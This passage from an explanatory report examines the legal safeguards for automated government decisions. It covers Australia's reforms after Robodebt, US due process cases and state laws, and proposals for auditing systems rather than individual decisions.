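The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the Australian government's bills, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that federal agencies need express authority in legislation before a computer can make an administrative decision under it. Parliament has given this authority piecemeal. In a 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. Only some include safeguards.

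The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions. The government agreed to consider both, iTnews reported that November in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. According to Carney, the 2024 consultation paper did not cover who would monitor and enforce the rules. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework.

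Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. She says in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* that it would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones and give those affected a right to a fast review.

The government has been widening the use of automation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a 2026 disability insurance bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including discretionary decisions. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review.

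People may not know that a computer made a decision. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did. The Attorney-General's Department says federal privacy policies must include information about automated decisions from 10 December 2026. Western Australia introduced its own rules for its public sector on 1 July 2026, according to *Privacy and accountability in automated decision making* (WA Government).

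### Carney's stress test

Carney tests the reforms since Robodebt with a thought experiment. He imagines a new welfare scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and another that uses machine learning or a language model. He asks whether people would discover the flaw, whether they could get their own decisions reviewed, whether one person's successful review would lead to wider action, and whether the government would put things right.

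Discovery would still be difficult. Under the new privacy rule, people may learn that an agency uses automation, but not how the system works. Cabinet documents remain exempt from freedom of information law because the government rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the exemption.

Review of individual decisions has improved. A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024 and can publish its important welfare decisions, so a department can no longer hide its defeats by declining to appeal. But Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 robodebts reached the old tribunal. People had to complete an internal review first, and nobody knows how many gave up after it.

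The tribunal also cannot review some harmful steps, because Australian courts generally treat only the final result of a process as a reviewable decision. Carney's example is a score used to sort unemployed people into different levels of support. The score affects whether they can meet the conditions for their payments, but they cannot ask the tribunal to review it. The CJEU avoided a similar problem by treating SCHUFA's score as a decision. In May 2026 the Australian government said it would replace its scoring tool.

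The most promising reform lets the tribunal's president refer a recurring problem to ministers, department heads and an advisory council, and requires the department to report within three months on what it has done. At Robodebt's pace of about 20,000 letters a week, a faulty scheme could send another 260,000 letters in that time. The president quickly referred a problem with how the department assigned people's wages to benefit periods, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. In another case, the tribunal did not detect that automated cancellations of unemployment payments had not followed the law since April 2022.

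Even a proven fault may not lead to a remedy. After a 2024 tribunal ruling on those wage calculations, the Australian department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly. But when British judges ruled against a comparable feature of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, the government refused to make general changes, arguing that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

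Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the pressures that produce bad schemes. His thought experiment cannot show how officials would behave next time, and some of the new powers have hardly been used. His warning about scale is stronger, because if a tribunal hears only one case in 2,000, the people in the remaining cases depend on somebody acting quickly for them.

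### Due process and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The main constraint on public agencies is the constitutional guarantee of due process. It requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property, including benefits the person is legally entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments.

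*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out how courts decide what procedure is enough. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. In that case the court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing.

The test suits automated decisions because a known error rate is direct evidence of the risk. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that Idaho's unreliable formula for setting disabled people's care budgets violated due process. In 2022 Michigan's highest court allowed people whom the state had accused of unemployment fraud using a computer system to seek damages for due process violations under the state constitution. Agencies also cannot easily avoid responsibility by blaming the tool, as the ruling on the cancelled humanities grants showed.

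Due process generally does not bind private companies, but some state laws do. Since January 2025, California has required that a physician or other qualified professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's own clinical circumstances. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files would not meet that requirement. The law does not govern Medicare Advantage plans, which follow federal rules.

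An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and bars uses that discriminate. It does not give applicants a general right to have a person reconsider the result. California law guards better against careless review because it specifies what the reviewer must consider.

### Which failure each tool addresses

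These laws rely on five main tools, and each is useful against a different failure.

| Tool | Failure it can address | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | A rule or score handles an unusual case badly | Errors the reviewer cannot recognise or has no power to change |
| Reasons | People cannot tell whether an appeal is worth making | Errors affecting people too ill or discouraged to appeal |
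| Audit | One fault affects many people | Faults outside the auditor's instructions |
| Liability | An organisation saves money by tolerating errors | Harm that nobody discovers or can prove |
| Advance testing | An agency is about to introduce a faulty method | Problems that appear after the software or its users change |

A reviewer with authority could help an older Australian with a rapidly worsening disease, but checking cases one by one would have been a slow way to find the missing diabetes calculation in Arkansas. An audit that recalculated a sample of results could have found it much sooner. Testing Robodebt on a few hundred people, by comparing their averaged income with their payslips, would have exposed the false debts before the department sent any letters.

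Giving patients reasons for decisions would most help those who seldom appeal but win when they do. Liability matters most when the organisation already knows about the errors and benefits from them.

The Dutch parents needed a change in the rule on full repayment, or in how the courts interpreted it. Officials and judges applied the rule as they then understood it, so even an accurate and well-explained decision could ruin a family.

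### The price of delay

Legal duties can also keep useful systems from people who need them. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo argues that US law has tried to make expert agencies accountable by adding procedures, until the procedures themselves became hard to understand. Revising one number in the national standard for fine particle pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. If an automated system would shorten a queue for care or correct a biased human process, each month of delay harms the people the system would have helped.

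This is a good reason to avoid a human check on every result. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 applications a month and its software would approve 90,000. At ten minutes each, checking every result would take about 16,700 hours, while checking only the refusals would take about 1,700. The agency could pay most people immediately and have someone examine the decisions most likely to hurt applicants. It would also need to check a sample of approvals, because a mistaken payment can become a debt later.

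Caputo proposes examining systems more than individual decisions. An agency would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, test results and versions, and would need a new procedure only when an update effectively changed the rule the system applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. Since one audit can cover many decisions, the cost would grow more slowly than the number of cases. The law could also limit the heaviest duties to the most serious uses. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact.

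A court can safely defer to an audit only if the audit covered the point in dispute. The consultants who reviewed the data behind Australia's aged-care tool did not review its modelling, so a court that deferred to their report would have learned little about whether the funding levels were right. For Caputo's proposal to work, auditors would need to publish what they did not review, and courts would need to withhold deference on those points.

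Carney doubts that governments will test their savings measures openly, because the pressure to meet budget targets discourages pilots and consultation. Australia requires express legislative authority for a computer to make decisions, which offers one way around this. Parliament could withhold that authority for a class of decisions until the agency has published an error rate from real cases and explained how it will find the people affected by errors.
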